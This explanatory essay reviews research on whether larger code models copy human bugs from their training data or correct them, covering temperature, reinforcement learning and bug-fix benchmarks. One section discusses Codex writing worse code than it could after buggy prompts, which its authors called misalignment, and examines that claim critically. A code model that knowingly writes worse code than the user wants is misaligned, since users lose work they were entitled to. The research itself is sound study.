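# Do More Capable Code Models Reproduce More or Fewer Human Bugs?

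## How a model could copy human bugs, and how it could correct them

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Such models entered everyday programming in 2021, when OpenAI introduced Codex and GitHub built its Copilot assistant on it. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* that 84% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to.

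Code models learn from code that people have published, much of it on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. Published code contains mistakes, such as a loop that runs one step too far, a missing check for an empty value, or a database query that lets an attacker insert commands. Models sometimes make the same mistakes. There are reasonable arguments, based on how these models learn, both for expecting a stronger model to copy the mistakes more faithfully and for expecting it to correct them.

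### What the training rewards

A model processes code as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. In the first and longest phase of training, the model takes in published code and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its learned numbers) to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

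Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token the programmer typed. The loss does not measure whether the program works.

Suppose that at some point in a common routine, 70% of programmers correctly type "<" and 30% mistakenly type "<=". If the model puts probability q on the right symbol, its average loss there is −(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1−q)). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that puts 99% on the right symbol has a much higher loss, 1.39, because it is penalised for being right more often than the programmers were.

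The 70% is a share of the people who would have written everything above that line, so it changes with the context. It might be 90% after tidy code and 50% after sloppy code. A good predictor adjusts for this, which is why OpenAI's 2021 test of Codex with buggy prompts matters so much here.

### How much of the training data is faulty

The best count comes from *Cracks in The Stack*, in which Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined the Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models. They looked up its file versions in an archive that holds the history of nearly all public projects. Then they checked whether each version had a newer one, and whether the programmer's note on the change contained a word like "fix", "bug" or "error".

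The full collection holds about 583 million file versions. Of these, 17.30% had a newer version, and in 17.31% of those cases the newer version fixed a bug. So about 3% of the collection consists of files with a bug that somebody had already fixed elsewhere. Half of the updates were made before mid-2020, years before the collection's release in 2024. In a smaller edition, filtered and with duplicates removed, 10.18% of files had a newer version and 14.36% of those were updated to fix a bug, or about 1.5% of that edition. It still contains files affected by 6,947 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) from the public CVE list.

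The 3% figure could be too high or too low. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 supposed fixes by hand, and three were not clearly fixes. One bad line also marks a whole file as faulty, so the share of faulty lines must be far smaller. But the count misses bugs in code that nobody runs, because nobody fixes them. About 58% of the file versions are first drafts that never changed again, which Jahanshahi and Mockus read as a sign of little use. Those files could contain many uncounted bugs.

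Some training code was correct when it was written but has since become outdated. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of urllib2, a Python 2 module for fetching web pages, which Python 3 no longer includes. A model trained on enough old Python may still use it in a new program.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bugs in the data reach a model's output, which Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test. Improta's team ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against known bad patterns, over 4.4 million Python functions, and it flagged 4.98% of them. They fine-tuned a small model (trained the finished model further) on all the functions and had it write 551,000 new ones, of which Semgrep flagged 5.85%. When they instead fine-tuned the original model only on the functions without flags or syntax errors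 and gave it the same prompts, the share fell to 2.16%. Success on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests, barely changed, from 51% before the cleaning to 50% after. One prompt asked for a hash of a vehicle's listing number. The first model used MD5, which security experts consider broken, and the second used the more secure SHA-256.

So at least some flaws pass from the training data to the output. The size of the drop should be read with caution, though, because the same scanner cleaned the data and graded the results, and more than half of what it found in the training set was poor practice, such as opening a file without naming its text encoding. The first model also produced flaws that it is unlikely to have copied. About 7% of its functions had syntax errors, against 0.84% in its fine-tuning data, and it often wrote "if" statements with the same instructions in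 both branches, which people rarely do. Drawing on 126 studies, Gao and colleagues likewise attribute some bugs in AI-generated code to flawed human code and others to the models' own limits.

### The case for imitation and the case for correction

The imitation prediction follows from the training objective. Models are trained to predict what a person would type, and people type bugs, so a better model should reproduce those bugs more often. It should also be better at inferring what kind of programmer wrote the code it is continuing. Where a weak model produces something average, a strong one can detect from the variable names and missing checks that the author is a beginner, and continue with a beginner's mistake.

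The correction prediction starts from how bugs are distributed. Most programmers get most lines right, and those who slip do so in different ways, so the correct pattern is the one that many people share. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) found evidence for this in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. They took 8,296 bug-fixing changes from ten Java projects and measured how improbable each line was under a simple statistical language model. Buggy lines were more improbable than other lines, and fixing them reduced the improbability by about 1.5 bits in the smallest fixes (one bit is a factor of two in probability). In one project, the bug was a call to a method named setSuccess where the same file had used trySuccess three times before.

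But Ray and colleagues also found a case that went the other way. A programmer had copied a line about maxChunkSize and forgotten to change the name to maxHeaderSize. The wrong line looked familiar because it was a copy, and the repaired line was the surprising one. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) expect well-trained models to assign low probability to faulty code, but they reject the inference that predictable code is correct, because the training loss "rewards imitation".

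What decides between the two predictions, at least on paper, is how the model turns its probabilities into text. The setting that controls this is the temperature, T. As Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, set out, the program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a choice between a correct option with probability p and a wrong one with 1−p, the chance of writing the correct one becomes:

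p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T))

At T = 1 this equals p. At T = 0.2 the exponent is 5. If 70% of programmers get the line right, 0.7^5 is 0.168 and 0.3^5 is 0.0024, so the model writes the correct line about 99% of the time. If only 40% get it right, the model writes the correct line about 12% of the time.

| Programmers who write the line correctly | Model at T = 1 | Model at T = 0.8 | Model at T = 0.2 |
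|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 38% | 12% |

In the same model at the same setting, rare slips vanish and common mistakes become nearly universal, so both predictions hold, but for different bugs. At T = 0.8 (the middle column), hardly any correction happens, so comparisons between experiments should account for temperature.

The clearest demonstration that a model can outdo the people it imitates comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on online games between players below a fixed rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature (T) was close to zero. They lost this advantage at T = 1, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting a model sampling at T = 1 can never beat the best of its sources.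 A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them at any temperature. The researchers' explanation is that weak players blunder in many different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while the stronger players' games were less varied. They call the effect "just denoising of errors".

Programmers rarely choose between exactly two options. If the wrong answers are varied enough, the right one can win with far less than half the vote. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from all of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, because the true answer was still the most common one. They add that real non-experts tend to share their misconceptions, in which case the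 most common answer can be wrong. A model might still do well if the people who understand a subject also write most of the code about it, but the MD5 example suggests they may not.

A bug can also win out when correct answers are split among several versions. Suppose 60% of programmers write a correct line, but in three equally popular versions, while the other 40% all write the same bug. If every version starts with a different token, a model at T = 0.2 writes the bug about 91% of the time. If the three correct versions share a first token that the bug does not, the model writes a correct version about 88% of the time. Only the spelling differs between the two cases, but it changes the result because temperature works on one token at a time, without looking ahead. Yang and colleagues make the related point that a model may be more likely to write a subtly wrong solution in several readable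 lines than a correct but dense single line, since each token of the wrong one is easier to predict.

### Three ways to count

Researchers measure copying with bug-fix pairs, each consisting of a faulty line that a person wrote and the line that later replaced it. They give the model the code above the faulty line and compare its continuation with both versions. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) generates five continuations per pair and counts only exact matches with the bug or the fix. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) also has categories for near misses, which makes sense because a bug with one renamed variable is still the same bug.

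Such work can produce three different measures, which people often confuse. The verbatim bug rate is the share of completions identical to the known faulty line. The bug/fix ratio is the number of completions that match the bug divided by the number that match the fix. The overall flaw rate is the share of completions with any error, whether or not a person ever made that error.

An invented example shows how far apart they can drift. Two models each complete the same 1,000 places where a programmer once wrote a bug:

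| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the human bug | 100 | 150 |
| Identical to the human fix | 100 | 300 |
| Some other line that works | 200 | 350 |
| Some other line that fails | 600 | 200 |
| Verbatim bug rate | 10% | 15% |
| Bug/fix ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Overall flaw rate | 70% | 35% |

The stronger model copies 1.5 times as many bugs as the weaker one, but it makes half as many errors in total and picks the fix twice as often as the bug. These results are consistent because the weaker model mostly writes lines unlike anything a competent person would write, so it seldom produces either the bug or the fix. Someone could conclude that better models copy more bugs or that the problem is going away, depending on whether they reported only copied bugs or only total errors.

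### What "stronger" means

Size is the number of parameters in a model, capability is how often its code works, as measured by tests, and generation is when the model came out. The three tend to rise together, but one can easily change without the others. Improta and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the share of HumanEval problems it solved rose from 39% to 51% with no change in size. They cite 52% for CodeLlama, which has 34 billion parameters, and 34% for StarCoder, which has 15 billion.

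Comparing models from one family is the best way to isolate the effect of size, but even these models can differ in other ways. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that the two smaller StarCoder2 models were trained on 17 programming languages and the largest on more than 600. Comparisons between generations are even harder to interpret, because the data, the size and the later training all change at once.

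That later training matters because it changes what the model learns to produce. Fine-tuning on instructions still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text it imitates is now a smaller, curated set of requests and good answers. Reinforcement learning on passing tests drops imitation as the target. The model writes whole programs, a test suite runs them, and training makes the ones that pass more probable, even if few people would have written them.

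For common mistakes, the second change could have a large effect. In the standard version, which Talwar and colleagues write out, the ideal result of training multiplies each program's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the weight of a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and β is 0.25, a correct program becomes about 55 times more likely relative to a faulty one. For the line that only 40% of programmers get right, this raises the probability of a correct version from 40% to 97%, whereas a low temperature lowered it to 12%.

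That sum assumes that the tests catch the bug and that the model sometimes writes the correct version to begin with. The second assumption matters because growing evidence, Talwar and colleagues report, suggests that this kind of training mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model already produces. The first assumption fails for many security flaws, because a program can pass every functional test and still let an attacker in. A vulnerability that no test checks for doesn't change the reward, which is one reason some researchers train models separately to write secure code.

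## Codex and prompts that already contain bugs

OpenAI's original Codex models had none of this later training, so they are a good place to look for plain imitation. OpenAI took GPT models that had learned from general text and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports results for eight sizes between 12 million and 12 billion parameters. Larger Codex models predicted unseen GitHub code better, with the loss falling by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in size. They also wrote better code, with the smallest model solving 2.0% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt and the largest solving 28.8%.

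Chen and colleagues looked for problems that would persist or get worse as models improved. One candidate was that a model able to write good code might write bad code because the code in its prompt is bad.

### Three buggy examples

The test used 158 HumanEval problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Prompts with examples contained three solved problems from those 30, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy, followed by a different problem for Codex to solve. Another version of the prompt had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs. The temperature was 0.2, so the models mostly produced their most likely outputs.

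The paper prints one of the buggy prompts. Its first function should list the planets between two given planets, but it only works if the planet nearer the Sun is given first. The second should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but sorts the whole sentence once per word. The third should list the prime numbers below a limit, but as printed it isn't valid Python, because its last line has an "if" without the "else" that Python requires there.

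Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the difference grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code reduced this difference only slightly. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so it was capable of better code than it wrote from an ordinary prompt.

Chen and colleagues plot the pass rates as curves and write that the gap between them "increases with model size". A growing gap does not necessarily mean that larger models did worse after buggy examples, because the gap also grows if both curves rise and one rises faster.

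The evaluation counts functions that fail their tests, so it measures the overall flaw rate, not the number of copied bugs. Because the three examples in the prompt solve other problems, Codex could seldom have failed by repeating a faulty line from them, and most of its mistakes must have been new. Pass rates don't show whether those mistakes resembled the ones in the examples.

### Misaligned, or just confused?

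Chen and colleagues describe the result as misalignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it produces a worse output than the user would prefer, even though it can produce the better one and can tell which of the two the user wants. A model that cannot write the better code is incompetent rather than misaligned. An ability counts even if it doesn't show in normal use, as long as a better prompt, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training, can bring it out.

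There is good evidence that Codex could write better code, because it did so after correct examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The prompt stated the request in plain English, and the researchers assume that fine-tuning Codex to detect such an instruction would be easy. That is probably true, but they did not try it. The assumption also makes the definition of misalignment very broad, because almost any failure to follow a clear instruction would count as long as the model sometimes succeeds at the task.

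Chen and colleagues think that unfamiliar input explains little of why Codex performs badly after buggy prompts. A model might be unable to write good code after a prompt unlike anything in its training data, but they argue that GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They also chose bugs that people commonly make, such as off-by-one loops and single-character typos, in code that compiles and often runs.

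This is a reasonable answer, but the paper has no experiment to back it up. A good control would use examples that are equally odd but correct, such as working functions with misleading names and roundabout logic. If those lowered the pass rate just as much, confusion would be the better explanation. The printed prompt also offers some support for the sceptic's view. One of its three functions doesn't compile, and the planet function fails an example in its own description, where the answer for Earth and Mercury should be Venus and the code returns nothing. GitHub has many bugs, but probably far fewer functions that contradict the worked example directly above them.

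### Inferring a careless author

If the sceptic is wrong and the prompts look like ordinary bad code to the model, the training objective may explain why three buggy functions would make the fourth one worse. Chen and colleagues predicted from that objective that Codex would follow confused or insecure code with more of the same.

This fits the case for imitation, in which a better predictor infers what kind of programmer wrote the code it is continuing. The model only has to learn that code with one mistake is more likely to contain others, and doesn't need to represent the author.

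Bayes' rule shows how much the model's skill could matter, using numbers invented for illustration. If 10% of authors are careless, the odds of a careless author are 1 to 9 before the model has processed any code. Suppose a weaker model detects each bug only faintly, so each buggy example counts as 2 to 1 evidence of carelessness. After three examples the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/9, or 8 to 9, which is a probability of 47%. If a stronger model detects each bug more clearly, so each example counts as 5 to 1 evidence, the odds after three examples are 125 to 9, or 93%.

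Now suppose that each model solves half as many problems when it writes as a careless author would. The weaker model solves 10% of problems as a careful author and 5% as a careless one, so after the buggy examples it solves about 7.6%. The stronger model solves 30% and 15%, and after the buggy examples it solves about 16%. The stronger model still writes twice as many working programs as the weaker one. But it has lost 47% of its potential, where the weaker model has lost 24%. (A low temperature would widen the difference, because it exaggerates whichever author the model thinks likelier.)

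So if larger models are better at this inference, they should lose a larger share of their successes when the prompt contains buggy examples. Chen and colleagues also suggested using the same mechanism as a remedy, by labeling the training code according to quality and then putting the "high quality" label in the prompt.

Models also copy unrelated code from their prompts. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put an unrelated function before each HumanEval problem, whose body was a single useless line. When that line marked the function as unfinished, Codex's success rate fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and 91.7% of its answers contained the same line. When the line was "return False", Codex repeated it in 65.6% of answers, even on problems that did not ask for a true-or-false result. CodeGen, Salesforce's code model, behaved similarly.

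The two explanations are hard to separate. A file that starts with an unfinished function often continues with more of them, and Jones and Steinhardt suggest that code on GitHub may follow this pattern. In another of their tests, the function placed before the problem began with correct lines from the real solution and then went wrong by looping over the inputs and printing them. When the prompt also included at least one line of the real solution, Codex put that loop into between 32% and 61% of its answers. Some of those answers still passed the tests, so Codex was not simply copying the whole wrong function.

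At least one test of flawed examples found no significant effect. In *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023), a model wrote its own example solutions before answering HumanEval problems. Among the answers that changed between right and wrong as the number of examples grew, the correctness of the examples made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the Codex result, because most of the examples were correct and all of the examples were very similar to one another.

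### What a growing gap means

Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a larger model solves 30% and 24%. The gap grows from 2 points to 6, but buggy examples cut each model's success rate by a fifth, so the larger model is no more sensitive to them.

The smallest Codex model solved so few ordinary HumanEval problems that its score could hardly fall. The gap in percentage points would therefore grow with model size even if buggy examples reduced every model's score by the same proportion. The idea that models infer what kind of author wrote the prompt predicts that the relative loss also grows with size. The paper's statement about the gap doesn't show whether it does.

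Chen and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they write that the misalignment "would likely persist and even get worse" with more data, parameters and training time. "Worse" could mean that the pass rate falls or that it rises more slowly than it could, and the difference matters a great deal to a user who wants working code.

### One wrong operator in a half-written function

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a related test in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* and reported the results by model size. They put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish, which is closer to how programmers use autocomplete.

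The researchers built two sets of problems. For the first, they took correct HumanEval solutions, changed one operator to its opposite (a plus to a minus, say), and cut the function off after the change. This gave 1,896 unfinished functions from 107 problems. The second set has 292 cases from programming contests in which a user submitted a wrong program and later a correct one. The model received the problem and the first half of the wrong program. For comparison, the researchers also tested each model separately with the correct version of the same half and with the problem alone.

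These are the results for three sizes of CodeGen, as the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Problems and model size | Correct draft | Buggy draft | Draft removed | Gap, correct minus buggy | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed operators, 350 million | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 42.3 points | 98% |
| Changed operators, 2 billion | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 51.8 points | 94% |
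| Changed operators, 16 billion | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 | 64.5 points | 94% |
| Contest bugs, 350 million | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 25.2 points | 91% |
| Contest bugs, 2 billion | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 33.5 points | 89% |
| Contest bugs, 16 billion | 49.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 41.4 points | 84% |

The gap grows with size in both sets, as it did for Codex. But the larger models solved more problems after a buggy draft and lost a slightly smaller share of their successes. Two sizes of InCoder, a model from another family, show the same pattern. Whether the problem appears to get worse or slightly better with size therefore depends on whether it is measured by the gap or by the relative loss.

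Every model did worse with a buggy draft than with no draft, whereas a sensible programmer who saw that the draft was wrong would ignore it and so should do no worse. On the contest bugs, which are real human bugs, the larger models lost a greater share of the successes they would have had without the draft. The smallest CodeGen model lost 27%, the middle one 50%, and the largest 55%. InCoder's loss also grew with size, from 59% to 72%. The changed operators show no such trend.

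These scores overstate the models' failures, because the models could only add code below the bug and could not fix it. In 25 of the 292 contest cases, the first half was already certain to print a wrong answer for some input, so no continuation could have been fully correct.

One HumanEval problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The correct draft loops over all pairs and checks that the two positions are different. The bug reverses this check, so the program compares each number only with itself. The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen usually wrote the same next lines after both drafts, as if the check were still correct. In 90% of the failed cases that Dinh and colleagues examined, the model's most common continuation was identical for the correct and the buggy draft.

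The model wrote what normally comes next, and the human's bug caused the failure. This is different from imitating a careless author. In one of its rare successes on this problem, the model added an instruction to skip the pair whenever the two positions were the same, which made the faulty condition harmless.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the two effects. Dinh and colleagues took the code that the model had written after the buggy draft and attached it to the correct draft. In the changed-operator set, this raised the 2-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.1% to 40.8%. The model reached 54.9% when it saw the correct draft from the start, so the code it wrote after the buggy draft was somewhat worse or had adapted to the bug. The smallest model's rate rose from 0.7% to 31.6%, compared with 43.0% when it saw the correct draft from the start. The two models lost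 about the same share of their successes, 26% for the larger and 27% for the smallest. That share should grow with model size if larger models infer more from a bug. It did not grow here, but two sizes and one changed operator make for a weak test.

With the contest bugs, attaching the new code to the correct draft raised the 2-billion-parameter model's pass rate only from 4.3% to 4.6%, compared with 37.8% when the model completed the correct draft itself. This doesn't fit Dinh and colleagues' conclusion from both results that models fail to react to bugs. If the model had ignored the contest bugs, its code should have worked once the bugs were gone. Either it adapted to the faulty half or it wrote worse code because of it. The contest drafts are also closer to what a careless author would write than code with a single changed operator, because they came from people who had got the problem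 wrong, often in more than one place.

Models can often locate the bug even when they don't act on it. Dinh and colleagues scored each line of a draft by how much less probable its tokens were than the ones a language model would have chosen. The highest-scoring line contained the bug in about 82% of the changed-operator cases and 53% of the contest cases. Ray and colleagues found the same signal in the bug fixes of Java projects.

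CodeGen and InCoder are old models, and for the scores above they only added code below the draft. Newer models can rewrite the whole draft, but they may still do better without it. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 submissions to the contest site Codeforces and matched each wrong one with the same person's later fix. They tested GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. The models solved more problems from scratch than by patching the wrong submission, even when the submission was close to its human fix. A programmer who needed only a small change might therefore have done better to give the model the problem without the draft.

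### Bad habits without a bad prompt

A model can also learn a mistake from its training data and repeat it when nothing in the prompt suggests a careless author. Chen and colleagues tested this with five prompts that asked Codex to set up one of two standard encryption methods, RSA or AES. They collected about 30,000 samples from models of different sizes and counted a sample as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2048 bits or AES in ECB mode. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the data remain visible.

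Codex models of every size often chose insecure settings, with no robust trend across a roughly tenfold range of sizes. For comparison, going from 300 million to 2.5 billion parameters raised Codex's HumanEval score from 13% to 21%. Better general coding ability did not clearly lead to safer choices of settings.

Chen and colleagues take the flat result as a sign that this too is misalignment. By their own definition, though, misalignment requires that the models could choose safe settings and could tell that the user wanted them, and this test shows neither. A simpler explanation is that short keys and ECB were common in Codex's training code. A larger model would learn such a pattern at least as well as a smaller one. The evidence is limited to two types of mistake and five prompts, and the researchers called for a larger study of common vulnerabilities.

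Jones and Steinhardt tested more directly whether Codex falls back on frequent code. Programmers often square numbers and then add them, for instance to compute a distance, but less often add the numbers first and then square the sum. The researchers asked Codex for both orders, using 12 combinations of simple operations. Codex got 50% right in the usual order and 17% in the unusual one. When switching to the unusual order led to an error, 75% of the answers were the correct solution to the more usual problem. In one case Codex correctly named its function "square_sum" but then summed the squares.

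This comes closer to copying than anything in the buggy-prompt test, because the wrong answer is a specific piece of code that people often write. But it isn't a human bug, because the code was right for the people who wrote it and wrong only for this request. Jones and Steinhardt also assumed, plausibly but without counting, that the usual order is more frequent on GitHub. They tested only one size of Codex, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model would be more or less likely to produce the frequent version.

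### When the usual meaning is wrong

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) compared models of different sizes. In Python, "len" gives the length of something and "print" displays it, but a programmer can swap the two names with a single line, so that "print" gives the length and "len" displays. The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a swap of two such names before each one. They paired the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with a version that used the swapped names correctly, and checked which of the two each model gave a higher probability.

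Every model in this part of the study preferred the wrong version every time. For GPT-3 and for OPT, a family of text models from Meta, the preference got stronger with size, an example of inverse scaling, where larger models perform worse. The models trained mainly on code did not follow this pattern. CodeGen's preference stayed about the same at all sizes, and the larger of two Codex models did better, though two sizes are too few to show a trend. Chat models, which had to pick the correct program from the two versions, also did poorly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude were right between 10% and 18% of the time, with the larger one scoring higher.

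With Codex, larger models seemed to react more to what was in the prompt, whereas here the larger text models reacted less. Both results still fit a model that predicts what people usually write. Buggy functions often come with more buggy functions, but hardly anyone swaps "len" and "print". The training data therefore contains almost no examples of what follows such a swap, and a better knowledge of ordinary Python favours the ordinary meanings. Memorisation is another possible cause. The wrong version was the function's original text from GitHub, so a model that had memorised some of these functions would prefer it for that reason alone, and larger models generally memorise more.

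Outsiders could no longer rerun the Codex part of this study by the time it came out, because OpenAI had closed public access to those models. Later researchers have tested the same weakness in a different form. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a small programming language together with its complete formal rules. In one version the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". The models had to work out the final values of a program's variables. These are the percentages they got right on short programs by people, with one of the two notations for the rules:

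| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, told to reason step by step | 77 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 |

The best model of 2025 had nearly overcome the problem on short programs. As o3-mini's results show, a high score with the usual meanings did not guarantee a high score with swapped ones. Long, deeply nested programs from an automatic generator were much harder. On these, swapping the meanings lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 69% to 26% and GPT-5-mini's from 51% to 14%. Scores also depended on the notation. QwQ, another reasoning model, scored 98% with the usual meanings in both notations, but with swapped meanings it scored 71% in one and 7% in the other.

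The best recent evidence on the effect of size within a family comes from Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They used the same small language but an easier task, in which the model had to say whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. With swapped meanings and step-by-step reasoning, the four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, scored 25%, 49%, 74% and 81% on the short programs. Scores therefore rose with size, the opposite of the inverse scaling in GPT-3 and OPT.

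Swapping the operators' meanings still lowered the scores of the three larger Qwen models by around 20 points each, and those of the three sizes of Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, by a similar amount. Marinov and colleagues point to division by zero as one error that models missed more often after the swap, when "*" meant division and "/" meant multiplication. One program in six contained that error, so missing it consistently would account for most of the 20 points.

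## Single-statement Java bugs: the bug, the fix, and what the model had seen

The tests so far put a bug or some other oddity in the prompt. Bug-fix pairs test copying more directly, because the model has to write the line that a programmer once got wrong. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from three families on pairs from 16,899 places in Java projects.

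### Where the bugs come from

The places come from ManySStuBs4J, a dataset that Karampatsis and Sutton built from the histories of 1,000 popular Java projects (*How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, 2019). They looked for changes whose commit message contained a word like "bug", "fix" or "mistake", kept those that altered only single statements, and removed obvious renamings. That left 153,652 changes, about a third of which matched at least one of 16 templates. The most common templates are a wrong variable name, a wrong method name and a wrong number.

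Bugs that match a template are called "simple stupid bugs", or SStuBs. A small change fixes them, and they look silly once found, but finding them is harder because the code still compiles. SpotBugs, a tool that scans Java code for likely mistakes, flagged only about 12% of them while producing more than 200 million warnings. The projects had roughly one such bug per 1,600 to 2,500 lines of code.

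Some items are not bugs. Karampatsis and Sutton checked 100 of the changes by hand and found that 94% were real bug fixes. Programmers might also have changed a number because they wanted a different time limit, not because the first one was a mistake.

Jesse's team started with 63,923 template matches. They dropped every case where the fix came with other code changes, which could have biased the model towards one version, and then removed duplicates. Each model received the code above the statement and generated 64 tokens, enough for almost all of the statements, which averaged 29 tokens. A completion counted as a bug or a fix only if it contained the whole buggy or fixed statement, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

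### More bugs, and many more fixes

| Model | Same as the bug | Same as the fix | Neither | Bug/fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 400 million | 3,672 | 1,852 | 11,375 | 1.98 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 4,102 | 2,756 | 10,041 | 1.49 |
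| CodeGen, 6 billion | 4,168 | 2,944 | 9,787 | 1.42 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex Cushman, perhaps 12 billion | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| Codex Davinci, perhaps 175 billion | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

(The Codex sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI did not publish them.)

In all three families, the larger models wrote more of both the known bugs and the known fixes. From the smallest CodeGen model to the largest, the number of verbatim bugs rose by 16% and the number of fixes by 72%, so the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 to 1.30.

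The share of the increase in matches that came from fixes varied by model family. The largest CodeGen model had 1,975 more matches than the smallest, and fixes made up 70% of the increase. For PolyCoder, the share was 48%. Davinci had 1,111 more matches than Cushman, but fixes made up only 39% of that increase.

Size also explains little of the difference between families. CodeGen with 2 billion parameters had a much lower ratio than Davinci, which was probably far larger and could process about four times as much of the file. The amount of Java in the training data doesn't explain the ranking either, since Java was one of PolyCoder's main languages, while Codex and CodeGen were trained mostly on Python. Jesse and colleagues found Codex's result surprisingly poor but could not examine its training data to find out why.

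More than half of every model's outputs matched neither the bug nor the fix. Three raters read 401 of these for the best model in each family and judged about 90% of them wrong. Some of the rest were equivalent to the bug or the fix but written differently. In one case, Codex wrote the number 1 where the fix used a constant whose value was 1. For the largest CodeGen, 7.0% of the sampled outputs were equivalent to the fix and 2.5% to the bug. If those shares hold for all of its unmatched outputs, its true ratio of bugs to fixes was about 1.15. The same correction lowers Davinci's ratio to about 1.75 and the largest PolyCoder's to about 1.66. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed, but exact matching probably overstates the ratios.

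The ratings also give a rough overall flaw rate, which was about 76% of lines for the largest CodeGen, 83% for Davinci and 84% for the largest PolyCoder. The largest CodeGen made fewer mistakes in total than the largest PolyCoder, even though it repeated more human bugs. The rates are high partly because the models were given only the code above the line, which often doesn't determine what comes next.

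### Why a ratio of 2 is not a bug rate

Jesse and colleagues sum up the first result as "Codex and LLMs produce twice as many SStuBs as correct code". This ratio applies only to places where a programmer made a mistake, because the dataset contains no others. It doesn't mean that two thirds of all the code Codex writes is buggy. The programmers themselves wrote the bug in all 16,899 cases, and Jesse and colleagues also point out that Davinci avoided 13% of these mistakes.

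Selecting places in this way also favours code where mistakes are likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that programmers make a mistake once in 2,000 times at a million ordinary places, and half the time at a thousand misleading places. Each kind of place produces 500 bugs, so the misleading places make up half of a bug dataset, although they are only 0.1% of the code. A model that imitated people perfectly would write the bug at about 25% of the places in the dataset, but at only about 0.1% of places across all of the code.

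In this example the perfect imitator writes the correct line at the other 75% of the places, so selection alone does not necessarily push the ratio above 1. The test's definition of a fix probably contributes too, because it accepts only one particular correct line when there may be several. Also, the person who fixed the bug often had information that isn't in the code above it, such as a failed test or a user complaint.

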